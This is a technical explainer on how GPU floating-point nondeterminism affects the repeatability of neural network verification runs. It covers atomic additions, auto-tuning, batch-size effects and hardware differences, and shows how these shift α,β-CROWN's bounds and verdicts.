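# GPU nondeterminism and the reproducibility of neural network verification runs

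## What a verification run computes and what it means to repeat it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given region, not only for the inputs that have been tested. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. The fastest verifiers run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do not always return the same bits for the same calculation. Two runs of one verifier on the same problem can therefore differ in the numbers they compute, the path the search takes, the running time and sometimes the answer. Many of these differences are harmless, but an engineer who wants to use the answer as evidence in certifying an aircraft component, for example, needs to know which differences are harmful.

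### The question a verifier answers

A common query concerns the local robustness of an image classifier. Suppose a network correctly classifies a picture of a ship from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network takes 3,072 numbers as input. It outputs a score for each of the ten classes and predicts the class with the highest score. The query is whether "ship" keeps the highest score for every picture that can be made by raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers by at most 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

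Testing cannot settle this because the region contains up to 3^3072 pictures (a number with 1,466 digits) even if we count only whole brightness steps, and it also contains all the real values in between.

To state the query mathematically, write f_j(x) for the score of class j on input x, and B for the box of permitted inputs. The margin F(x) is the smallest of the nine differences f_ship(x) − f_j(x), one for each wrong class. The property is

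F(x) > 0 for all x in B,

and any x in B with F(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the general form: for every x, if a precondition P(x) holds, then a postcondition Q(f(x)) holds. Robustness is one case. Another comes from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where one property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

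A verifier returns one of three verdicts, though their names vary: verified, violated or unknown. In the competition format, the property file describes a counterexample, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable: no input fits the description) means that the property holds, and "sat" means that it fails. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to the verifier α,β-CROWN, uses "verified", "violated" and "unproven". Its worked example runs a quick version of the procedure on 20 images of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.01, and gets 4 verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven. "Unknown" or "unproven" means that the verifier did not establish whether the property holds, which can happen because it ran out of time or because its bounds were too loose.

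### One run of α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN (also spelled alpha-beta-CROWN) has the best competition record of any verifier. It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, and came first again in the results that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves, on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict costs 150.

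One of the 2026 benchmarks consists of queries like the one about the ship. It uses CIFAR-10 images, changes of up to 1/255, and two small vision transformers, and it allows 100 seconds per query. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts finds a counterexample and images that a simple bound computation already verifies, so the remaining queries are harder to decide.

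*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A run begins by trying to find a counterexample to the property. Projected gradient descent starts from many points in the box, moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, moves any point that has left the box back into it, and repeats. If a point reaches F(x) ≤ 0, the run stops and returns "violated" with that point as the counterexample. MathWorks gives 100 steps and 64 random restarts as the defaults. The random starting points depend on a seed, not on the GPU, and the user can easily remove this source of variation by fixing the seed.

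If the attack finds no counterexample, one may still exist, so the verifier computes a lower bound on F. It works backwards through the network, replaces each nonlinear function with a pair of straight lines that enclose it, and gets a linear function of the input that lies below F everywhere in the box. The lowest value of this linear function is easy to find because it occurs at a corner of the box. If that value is positive, F is positive throughout the box and the verdict is "verified". If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true margin might never drop below 0.3 even when the bound is −0.8. The α in the name stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines. The program tunes these slopes to raise the bound, over 100 iterations by default.

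Problems that remain open go to branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts and bounds each part separately. Li and colleagues describe cutting the input box in two, which suits control problems with few inputs. Halving the range of one pixel value changes very little when there are 3,072 inputs, and the default that MathWorks lists is to split on unstable neurons instead. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a neuron is unstable if the bounds on its input allow both signs. Splitting on it creates one subproblem that assumes a negative input and another that assumes a positive one. The neuron is exactly linear in each, which tightens the bounds in later layers. The β in the name stands for the extra parameters that add these assumptions to the bound computation.

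The verifier discards every subproblem with a positive lower bound and splits the rest again. When none are left, it returns "verified". If it reaches the time limit first, it returns "unknown". Li and colleagues' version also keeps searching the subproblems for counterexamples as they shrink.

A verification run takes three files as input. In Frama-C's repository for CAISAR, a platform that calls several verifiers, the command that runs α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu specifies a network file, a property file and a configuration file, along with a time limit and a device (in this case, the CPU).

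The network comes in a format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal semantics, and that its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence without a proper mathematical specification. Two programs can therefore follow the same ONNX file and carry out its arithmetic differently. The property comes in a format called VNN-LIB, in which a robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines.

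The configuration file holds the seed, the bounding method, the splitting rule and the batch size, which is the number of subproblems the GPU handles together. Changing the configuration changes the computation, even if the network and property stay the same. The batch size is 64 by default, but the file the developers provide for ACAS Xu, as MathWorks reproduces it, sets it to 1,000.

A "violated" result comes with a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it, but in the competition a "verified" result ("unsat") comes with nothing comparable to check. Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, so an "unsat" result stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

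### Rounding, and why the work goes to a GPU

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant bits, roughly seven decimal digits. When the exact result of an operation needs more, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearest number the format can hold and, in a tie, picks the one whose last bit is zero. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because 16,777,217 needs 25 bits. For numbers of ordinary size, the relative error of one operation is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The 1/255 in the query has no exact binary form, so it is rounded before the main computation starts.

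The same operation on the same two numbers gives the same result every time. Runs differ because a GPU may add a long list of numbers in a different order. Rounding also raises a separate concern about soundness. A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when the property is false, but the usual proof that its bounds are valid assumes exact real numbers. Rounding may push a computed lower bound slightly above its exact value. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool, another VNN-COMP entrant, but on the CPU.

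Verifiers use GPUs because bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs perform fastest. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. The subproblems of branch and bound are also independent enough for the GPU to process tens of thousands at once. Older approaches, which hand the whole problem to a general-purpose logical or integer-programming solver, exploit this parallelism poorly and scale badly. Ten of the thirteen tools at VNN-COMP 2026 ran on machines with a GPU, although one of the ten, NNV, used it for only one of its methods.

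A verification run on a GPU depends on the particular card. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that standard implementations need the network's weights and the matrices of the bound computation to fit entirely in one GPU's memory. A card with less memory may require a smaller batch, which changes the computation.

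### Four things a repetition can preserve

Suppose somebody runs the ship query again with the same three files. The second run may preserve

- every bit of every number computed, in which case the verifier is run-to-run deterministic on that problem;
- the bounds, to within a tolerance fixed beforehand;
- the verdict, whatever happened to the numbers on the way, which makes the run verdict-reproducible;
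- the truth of the verdict, meaning that whatever the second run asserts about the network is in fact so.

Here is a case with invented numbers, in which the property really does hold and the bounds settle it without any splitting.

| What to compare | First run | Second run | Preserved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bits of the lower bound on the margin | 0.01372841 | 0.01372838 | no |
| Lower bound, to within 0.000001 | 0.01372841 | 0.01372838 | yes |
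| Verdict | verified | verified | yes |
| Truth of the verdict | true | true | yes |

The two bounds differ by 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the distance of each from zero is hundreds of thousands of times larger than that difference. A reviewer who required bit-identical results would reject a valid repetition.

Reproducing a run at one level of the list does not always guarantee the next level. If every bit is identical throughout, the second run reaches the same verdict unless it is slower and the time limit cuts it short. If the bounds are only close, the verdict is the same only if zero does not lie between them. For example, if the first run computes a bound of 0.0000002 and the second agrees to within 0.000001, the second bound could be negative and the verdict could change.

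A verdict can change between runs, for example from "verified" to "unknown", without either run asserting anything false. A verdict can also be the same on every run and wrong every time. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entrant, samples the network's outputs but does not compute outer bounds on them. It can answer "unsat" based on those samples alone, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Repeating such a run exactly adds no evidence that the property holds.

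A flip from "verified" to "violated" is the serious kind because, if both runs concern the same mathematical function, at least one of the verdicts is false. The runs may concern different functions, however. The network in exact arithmetic differs slightly from the network as a particular chip computes it, and near F(x) = 0 a property can hold for one and fail for the other.

So far, "again" has meant on the same machine. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms that separate this case from repetition on a different machine. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines them in its international vocabulary. Its *repeatability condition of measurement* covers replicate measurements over a short period with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Its condition for reproducibility involves different locations, operators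 and measuring systems, and the JCGM adds that a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

The terms apply fairly easily to computing. The Association for Computing Machinery's policy *Artifact Review and Badging* treats the result of a computational experiment as a measurement of "a virtual object". Under the policy, results should agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment rather than exactly, and differences should not change a paper's main claims. For a verification run, the closest equivalent is getting the same verdict.

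ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), and now calls a result reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same setup. But a verifier's arithmetic depends on the GPU, the driver and the library versions, not on who runs the command. JCGM's distinction therefore fits better, if we treat the hardware and software together as the measuring system. Running the ship query twice on one workstation then tests repeatability, while running it from the same three files at a laboratory with a different GPU tests reproducibility.

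Each of the four comparisons can be made under either condition, but the second is harder to meet. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports cases where the same counterexample gave different network outputs on different hardware because of rounding, so a violation found during verification could disappear in the evaluation. Replaying a counterexample takes only a single pass through the network, with no bounds or search. Repeating a run on the same machine doesn't guarantee the same result either. MathWorks lists an α,β-CROWN setting, off by default, that makes the tool use deterministic algorithms, with "slower performance but better reproducibility".

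## Why a GPU can return different sums for the same numbers

Floating-point arithmetic rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Take 2^24, 1, 1 and −2^24, whose exact sum is 2. In 32-bit arithmetic the answer depends on how we group them:

| Order | Steps | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left to right | 2^24 + 1 → 2^24, then 2^24 + 1 → 2^24, then 2^24 − 2^24 | 0 |
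| In two pairs | 2^24 + 1 → 2^24 and 1 − 2^24 = −16,777,215, then add the two | 1 |
| Ones first | 1 + 1 = 2, then 2^24 + 2 = 16,777,218, then subtract 2^24 | 2 |

As in the earlier example, 2^24 + 1 (16,777,216 + 1) rounds back to 16,777,216. The additions that produce −16,777,215 and 16,777,218 are exact because both results fit in 24 significant bits. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

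This example is extreme because two huge numbers cancel and leave only the small ones. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) give more typical figures in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. They added up lists of random 64-bit numbers in order, then shuffled each list and added it up again. The two totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a list of 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million numbers. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 500 million times further apart than 64-bit numbers of the same size, so 32-bit totals vary correspondingly more.

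Each entry of a matrix product in a verifier is a sum like these. For the ship picture, each neuron in a fully connected first layer would add up 3,072 products. Two runs differ only if something changes the order of the additions or the arithmetic itself.

### Fixed trees and atomic additions

A GPU runs a program called a kernel, such as one matrix multiplication, on many thousands of threads at once, grouped into blocks. Threads in the same block share a small, fast memory and can wait for each other, while different blocks run on different processors of the chip and finish at unpredictable times. A reduction combines many numbers into one, and there are two basic ways to do it in parallel.

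The first is a fixed tree. With the four numbers above and two threads, it works like this:

1. Thread A adds the first and third numbers and gets 2^24. Thread B adds the second and fourth and gets −16,777,215.
2. Both threads wait at a barrier until each has stored its result.
3. Thread A adds the two results and gets 1.

If thread B is slow on one run, thread A waits longer and then performs exactly the same addition. The answer is 1 on every run, even though the exact sum is 2, so a repeatable sum is not necessarily accurate. A list of a million numbers needs 20 such rounds. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes the version in NVIDIA's CUB library, where the program fixes the whole sequence in advance. Each thread first adds up its own share, groups of 32 threads combine their results, each block combines the results of its groups, and a second kernel adds up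 the block totals.

The second way uses atomic additions. All threads add into a single memory cell that starts at zero. For each addition, the hardware reads the cell, adds the number and writes the total back before another thread can touch the cell. No number gets lost, but the threads add their numbers in whatever order they arrive. Four threads can arrive in 24 orders. With our four numbers, 16 of these orders give a sum of 2, four give 1 and four give 0.

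The order of arrival changes between runs because it depends on conditions that the input files don't control. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists several: which threads are waiting for memory, what the caches contain, the clock frequency, and whether heat has slowed the chip.

Atomic operations on integers don't make the sum vary, because integer addition gives the same total in any order. Some of the repeatable methods that Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested use an atomic integer counter to detect which block finishes last. That block then adds all the block totals in a fixed order, so the sum is the same whichever block finishes last.

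### What can change a result

Atomic additions are the best-known cause of varying results. Most of the other causes do not show up when someone repeats a run on the same machine.

| Cause | What changes | Would an identical rerun on the same machine show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic floating-point additions | The order in which threads add to a memory cell | Yes, possibly on every run |
| A library that times several algorithms and keeps the fastest | The algorithm | Yes, if the program repeats the timing when it starts |
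| Batch size or the shape of an array | The kernel, or how it divides up a sum | No, as long as the rerun forms the same batches |
| Reduced-precision matrix units | Precision and order inside a hardware instruction | No |
| Another GPU model or library version | Potentially any of the above | No, only a move or an upgrade shows it |

A programming error, like atomic addition, can make the sum vary between runs. If a programmer leaves out a barrier, a thread may read a partial sum before another thread has finished writing it. The result then depends on timing and may be wrong by more than a rounding difference.

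### Where atomic additions still occur

Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured how much sums vary with atomic additions by generating 100 arrays of a million 64-bit numbers and summing each one 10,000 times. Their method added the numbers within each block in a fixed tree, then combined the block totals with atomic additions. The deviations from the sum given by a fully fixed tree followed a normal distribution, and for uniformly distributed numbers the largest deviation grew with the square root of the array's length. When they used atomic additions throughout, the deviations no longer followed a normal distribution, so someone who assumes Gaussian noise when estimating the spread from a few repeated runs could get it wrong.

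Atomic additions brought little or no gain in speed. On a V100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2017, 100 sums of about four million numbers took 6.46 milliseconds with the mixed method and 6.47 with a fixed tree. Atomic additions alone took 872 milliseconds, because every thread had to wait for the same memory cell. On the newer GH200, the fixed tree was 7.8% slower than the mixed method. On AMD's MI250X, a repeatable method was the fastest. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to use atomic additions for plain sums.

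Some other operations are harder to make repeatable without losing speed. One is index_add in PyTorch, the library that α,β-CROWN is written in. It adds rows of one array into selected rows of another, and several source rows may go to the same destination. On an H100, Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured 161 microseconds for the repeatable version and 12.8 for the nondeterministic one. They also tested the operations that PyTorch documents as nondeterministic, running each 10,000 times over a range of settings. Nine gave varying results, including index_add, cumulative sums and transposed convolutions, and the largest average relative difference was about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

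Even when a network's weights are fixed, these operations can change its output. In a small graph network whose only source of variation was index_add, nondeterministic inference altered about 12% of the output values, and the average relative difference over all values was 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained the network 1,000 times with the same data and starting point, they got 1,000 different sets of weights.

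Those measurements date from 2024 and concentrate on operations already known to vary. A broader sample suggests that such operations are uncommon. In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) examined 100 GPU kernels written by a language model for a standard benchmark. Only one used a floating-point atomic addition. They delayed memory operations in the kernels to force threads into unusual orders, then compared the full contents of memory after each run. The other kernels appeared deterministic, both in these tests and on inspection. However, the sample contains single operations, such as a matrix product or a convolution. A verifier chains thousands of operations together, so a single atomic kernel among them could make the whole run vary.

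### Libraries that choose an algorithm by timing it

A convolution slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Libraries contain several algorithms for it. One rearranges the image into a large matrix and does an ordinary matrix multiplication. Winograd's method first transforms the image and the filter so that it needs fewer multiplications, and it rounds at several stages. Another uses the Fourier transform. The algorithms would give the same result in exact arithmetic, but they perform different operations, so their rounding errors differ.

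No algorithm is fastest for every filter and image size, so some frameworks pick one by trial, a practice called auto-tuning. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) studied its effect in TensorFlow 2.5.0 in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. Just before the first inference, TensorFlow filled a buffer with random data and timed each candidate algorithm once, so a brief delay on the connection between processor and GPU could change which one it chose.

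In one experiment, a network processed the same input 33 times on a P100 GPU, in a new session each time. The framework chose six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs. For some layers, it used up to three different algorithms. Different algorithms didn't always produce different results. Two variants of the matrix method gave identical bits because they differ only in whether they store the rearranged image in memory or compute it as they go.

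In the main experiment, Schlögl and colleagues compared 75 platforms, 64 on CPUs and 11 on GPUs. A single fixed network and input gave up to 26 different output vectors. Every GPU's output differed from all the others, and 39 of the 99 GPU results varied when repeated on the same platform, while none of the CPU results did. The deviations rarely changed which class the network predicted, so comparing accuracy scores would usually have missed them. CPU libraries can vary too. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that its matrix routines can return slightly different results from run to run, again because of the order of summation.

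Schlögl and colleagues found that all outputs were deterministic once they controlled for the causes they had identified, so they ruled out races between threads. Without those controls, the results still looked random to someone rerunning the program.

The figure of 39 in 99 comes from an old TensorFlow version with auto-tuning switched on, so it is not a reliable guide to current software. PyTorch can switch off the same feature in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks, and cuDNN then chooses the same algorithm every time. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* lists "off" as the default in version 7.0.1 of its TAO training toolkit. A verifier's user would need to check this setting before attributing a difference between runs to a deeper cause.

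### Batch size, and the claim that concurrency explains everything

A common explanation for all this variation is that GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, so the GPU adds numbers in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for why language models' answers vary, and writes a reduction as a sum over a permutation of the inputs, with the permutation "determined by thread scheduling".

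*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes that concurrency is enough to cause these differences. If it were, repeating a large matrix multiplication on a GPU should sooner or later give a different result. He multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices 1,000 times, and every product exactly matched a reference result computed beforehand. The multiplication used thousands of threads and 16-bit floating-point numbers, but no atomic additions. According to Thinking Machines Lab, nothing in a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output, uses atomic additions either.

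A second test changed only the batch size, here the number of rows multiplied by the matrix at once. He multiplied a single row by a large matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. Mathematically, the other rows have no influence on the shared row's result, but the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25.

That number is so large because the test exaggerates the effect by design. Each result is the sum of 4,096 products of inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. Many of these products are hundreds of thousands in size, but they largely cancel. Their absolute values add up to roughly two billion, and 1,669 is less than a millionth of that. As in the four-number example, rounding errors that are tiny compared with the individual terms become visible once the terms cancel.

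The batch size matters because it affects how a GPU divides up a matrix multiplication. The GPU cuts the output into tiles, and a single processor computes all the sums in a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 entries with tiles of 128 by 128 makes 64 tiles, so more than half of an H100's 132 processors would be idle. The library can then switch to a kernel that also splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different processors and adds the partial sums at the end. This method is called split-K because K conventionally stands for the length of the sums. On our four numbers, one processor working from left to right would get 0, and two processors taking half the list each would get 1. Each method gives the same answer on every run, but a larger batch has more tiles, which removes the need to split, so the result for an item already in the batch can change.

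A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives bit-identical results for an item regardless of which other items are processed with it. Thinking Machines Lab tested whether the lack of this property explains the variation in a real system. They asked Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the same question 1,000 times, using the setting that always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The lab concluded that most of the variation users see comes from the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size.

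This is good evidence, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and the effect disappeared. The data from Yuan and colleagues don't contradict it, because they compared 12 configurations made from two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, each of which can change the order of addition regardless of thread scheduling. Their results also show how much precision matters. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations with a 16-bit format called BF16, and zero with 32-bit numbers. On another set the 32-bit figure was 0.12 points, so higher precision reduced the variation but didn't always remove it.

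Newer work supports the Thinking Machines account. Cankaya ran several language models repeatedly with the hardware, software and batch size fixed and no deterministic settings switched on. The results were bit-for-bit identical except with some models whose weights had been compressed to integers. He traced the variation to a kernel that uses atomic additions, and for one of the affected models, switching to a different kernel removed it. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, found the same pattern in six image generators. Every exact replay they report matched bit for bit, but an image usually changed when they generated it in a batch of eight instead of alone. All 100 images changed for Emu3.5, a 34-billion-parameter model, while HiDream-O1's images stayed the same in two of the three number formats they tried.

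It is less clear whether the other items in a batch matter beyond their number. Cankaya never saw their content affect a result, and in some cases batches of four and five gave identical bits. Thinking Machines Lab notes that most libraries give the same result wherever an item sits in a batch, but one method, stream-k, divides sums differently for different parts of the output. In one experiment, Conde and colleagues shuffled the members and positions of batches of eight, and 197 of 3,150 pairs of images made from the same prompt differed. In a larger run of the same model, none of 7,675 pairs differed.

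The conclusion about server load doesn't directly apply to a verifier on a workstation, where no other users' requests change the batches. The verifier forms batches from its own subproblems, so if two runs have been identical up to some point, their next batches are identical too. Batch size therefore explains why changing α,β-CROWN's setting from 64 to 1,000 can change a bound, but not why two runs with the same files first differ. Possible causes of that first difference are atomic additions, auto-tuning, or a batch size that the program adjusts to the free memory.

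The finding that atomic additions are absent applies only to forward passes, and a verifier also runs other computations. Bound propagation needs a transposed convolution to carry a linear function back through a convolutional layer, and this is one of the nine operations that Shanmugavelu and colleagues saw vary. Tuning the α slopes also requires a backward pass to compute gradients. Thinking Machines Lab and Cankaya both say that some backward passes still use atomic additions, such as the one in FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for transformers. Concurrency does not explain all the variation in language model servers, but none of these experiments ran a verifier, so concurrency's share of the variation in α,β-CROWN remains unmeasured.

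### Matrix units, GPU models and library versions

Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. They usually take numbers of 16 bits or fewer as input and use a special procedure to add the products. On the A100, according to Cankaya, the circuit takes eight products and a running total, shifts them all to line up with the largest, cuts off the bits outside a 26-bit window, and adds what remains as integers. The order of the numbers within such a group therefore doesn't affect the sum. By this description, our four numbers would give 2 in any order, because the two 1s just fit into the window. If the window were one bit narrower, both 1s would be cut off and the answer would be 0.

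A tensor core works the same way every time, so an identical rerun doesn't reveal its effect on the sum. A difference appears when a library uses tensor cores in one case and ordinary arithmetic in another, which can happen when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the fastest kernels for a batch of one usually don't use tensor cores. A verifier working in 32-bit arithmetic uses them only if its libraries run 32-bit multiplications on them.

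The window's width and other circuit details also vary between GPU generations, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. Libraries also choose kernels by GPU model, so two GPU models may divide the same sum differently even without tensor cores. In *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, Icey reported that the same program computed one 32-bit dot product (a sum of pairwise products) on two GPUs and the results differed by 0.000015 or 0.000031.

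Deterministic settings don't remove differences between GPU types. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic options, and the training runs still diverged. When Conde and colleagues moved one image generator from an RTX 6000 Ada to an RTX A6000, no image stayed bit-identical, and the average visual difference was about the same as between generating an image alone and generating it in a batch. Their models ran mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which magnify rounding differences, so we can infer little about 32-bit bounds from the size of these changes.

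NVIDIA limits its reproducibility guarantee for cuBLAS, its main matrix library, in the same way. According to the documentation quoted in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a given version produces the same bits on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processors, but other versions may not. The condition about processors matters on shared machines, where a job may get only part of a GPU. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) shows that changing a kernel's share of the GPU can change how it splits a sum, and therefore the output bits. A rerun on the same card can differ even if the user changes nothing.

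Only some software upgrades change the results. Cankaya compared versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, on A100 cards. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave bit-identical results. A language model's internal values differed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1, because the newer library selected different kernels and the differences accumulated from layer to layer. An engineer who records only "CUDA 12" may therefore be unable to repeat a result.

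Cankaya got identical bits from cards of the same model, A100s, at two different cloud providers. He also wrote a CPU program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models, including the order of every sum. For the main building blocks of a small language model, its results matched the real GPUs' bit for bit. Differences between GPU models are therefore predictable in principle, at least for kernels without atomic additions. But predicting them requires knowing the exact kernel, its order of summation and the chip's arithmetic, and a verifier's three input files contain none of these.

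## How rounding differences change the verifier's bounds

Adding the same numbers in a different order usually changes only the last digit or two of a sum. α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin from thousands of such sums, adjusts its parameters, and repeats the calculation many times. The difference between two runs may stay that small, or it may grow enough that one run verifies the property immediately while the other has to split the problem.

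### The lines around a ReLU

Suppose the verifier has already worked out that the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. CROWN, the bound propagation method at the core of α,β-CROWN, encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope between 0 and 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

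Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, explain how to carry these lines through a whole network. The calculation starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line, so the new expression can't exceed the margin. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the layer before, so a matrix multiplication rewrites the expression in terms of that layer. Repeating these two steps eventually leaves a linear function a·x + b of the network's input. On a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, its lowest value is

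a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

For the ship picture, the bracket contains 3,072 absolute values, so even this last step is a long sum whose result depends on the order of addition. The same procedure computes the ranges [l, u], treating each neuron in turn as if it were the network's output.

α-CROWN is the version that tunes the slopes. It computes the gradient of the bound, which gives the effect of a small change in each slope, moves every slope a step in the direction that raises the bound, and puts any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 back at its edge.

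β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, handles splits by adding a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the subproblem with z ≥ 0 it adds −βz to the expression, and in the subproblem with z < 0 it adds +βz. Both terms are zero or negative inside their own subproblem, so the expression still can't exceed the margin there. Outside the subproblem the term can be positive, and it can cancel whatever was pulling the minimum over the box down. The program tunes β by gradient steps as well.

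### A network with a margin of one millionth

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and a small constant c:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + c.

This is |x| + c, so its true minimum is c, at x = 0. Both neurons are unstable and both have positive weights, so CROWN replaces them with α₁x and −α₂x. The linear function is (α₁ − α₂)x + c, and its lowest value on the interval is

c − |α₁ − α₂|.

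The bound is exact whenever the two slopes are equal, whatever their value. Suppose c is 10⁻⁶ and two runs finish tuning with slightly different slopes.

| | α₁ | α₂ | Lower bound | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First run | 0.5000005 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 | Verified at once |
| Second run | 0.5000020 | 0.5 | −0.0000010 | The verifier must split |

Both bounds are correct, since neither exceeds the true minimum of 0.000001. The second is just too low to settle the question.

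Suppose the second run splits on the first neuron. Where x ≥ 0, that neuron outputs x, and adding the term −βx makes the expression (1 − α₂ − β)x + c. The bound is c − |1 − α₂ − β|, and with α₂ = 0.5, choosing β = 0.5 raises it to c. Where x < 0, the neuron outputs zero and the expression is (β − α₂)x + c, so β = 0.5 gives c again. Both halves now have a positive bound, so the second run also returns "verified".

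In this small case the program could have closed both halves without β by setting α₂ to 1 in one half and 0 in the other. If it splits the second neuron too, no slopes remain to tune. On the part with x ≥ 0 the network is then x + c, but the program still minimizes over the whole interval from −1 to 1, so without multipliers the bound would be c − 1.

The multipliers also have to be within a millionth of the right value, and splitting does not guarantee that. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is complete, meaning it settles every problem given enough time, but the proof relies on the bound reaching its optimum once all unstable neurons are split. Soundness in exact arithmetic doesn't require this, because any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound.

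### Where a first difference could come from

α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with a PyTorch-based library called auto_LiRPA. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists the operations that may return different results on identical inputs. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* doesn't name the PyTorch operations behind each step, so the following matches are inferences from the mathematics and the settings.

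| Step in the calculation | Likely entries on PyTorch's list |
| --- | --- |
| Running a convolutional layer on a GPU | Conv2d |
| Carrying a linear function back through a convolution | ConvTranspose2d |
| Storing slopes and ranges for only some of the neurons | index_add, scatter_add_, and the gradients of gather and index_select |
| Computing gradients through certain pooling layers | AvgPool3d, MaxPool3d and the adaptive pooling layers |
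| Multiplying matrices | Some CUDA operations, unless an environment variable fixes the workspace of cuBLAS |

The third row is based on a default that MathWorks lists as "sparse α", which suggests that the program picks out the neurons that need a slope and later puts the results back in place. Atomic additions tend to occur in this kind of gathering and scattering. Another setting controls how the program handles convolutions. The default, "patches", is efficient but doesn't support every network. The "matrix" mode is slower but supports more networks, and the two modes may well call different operations.

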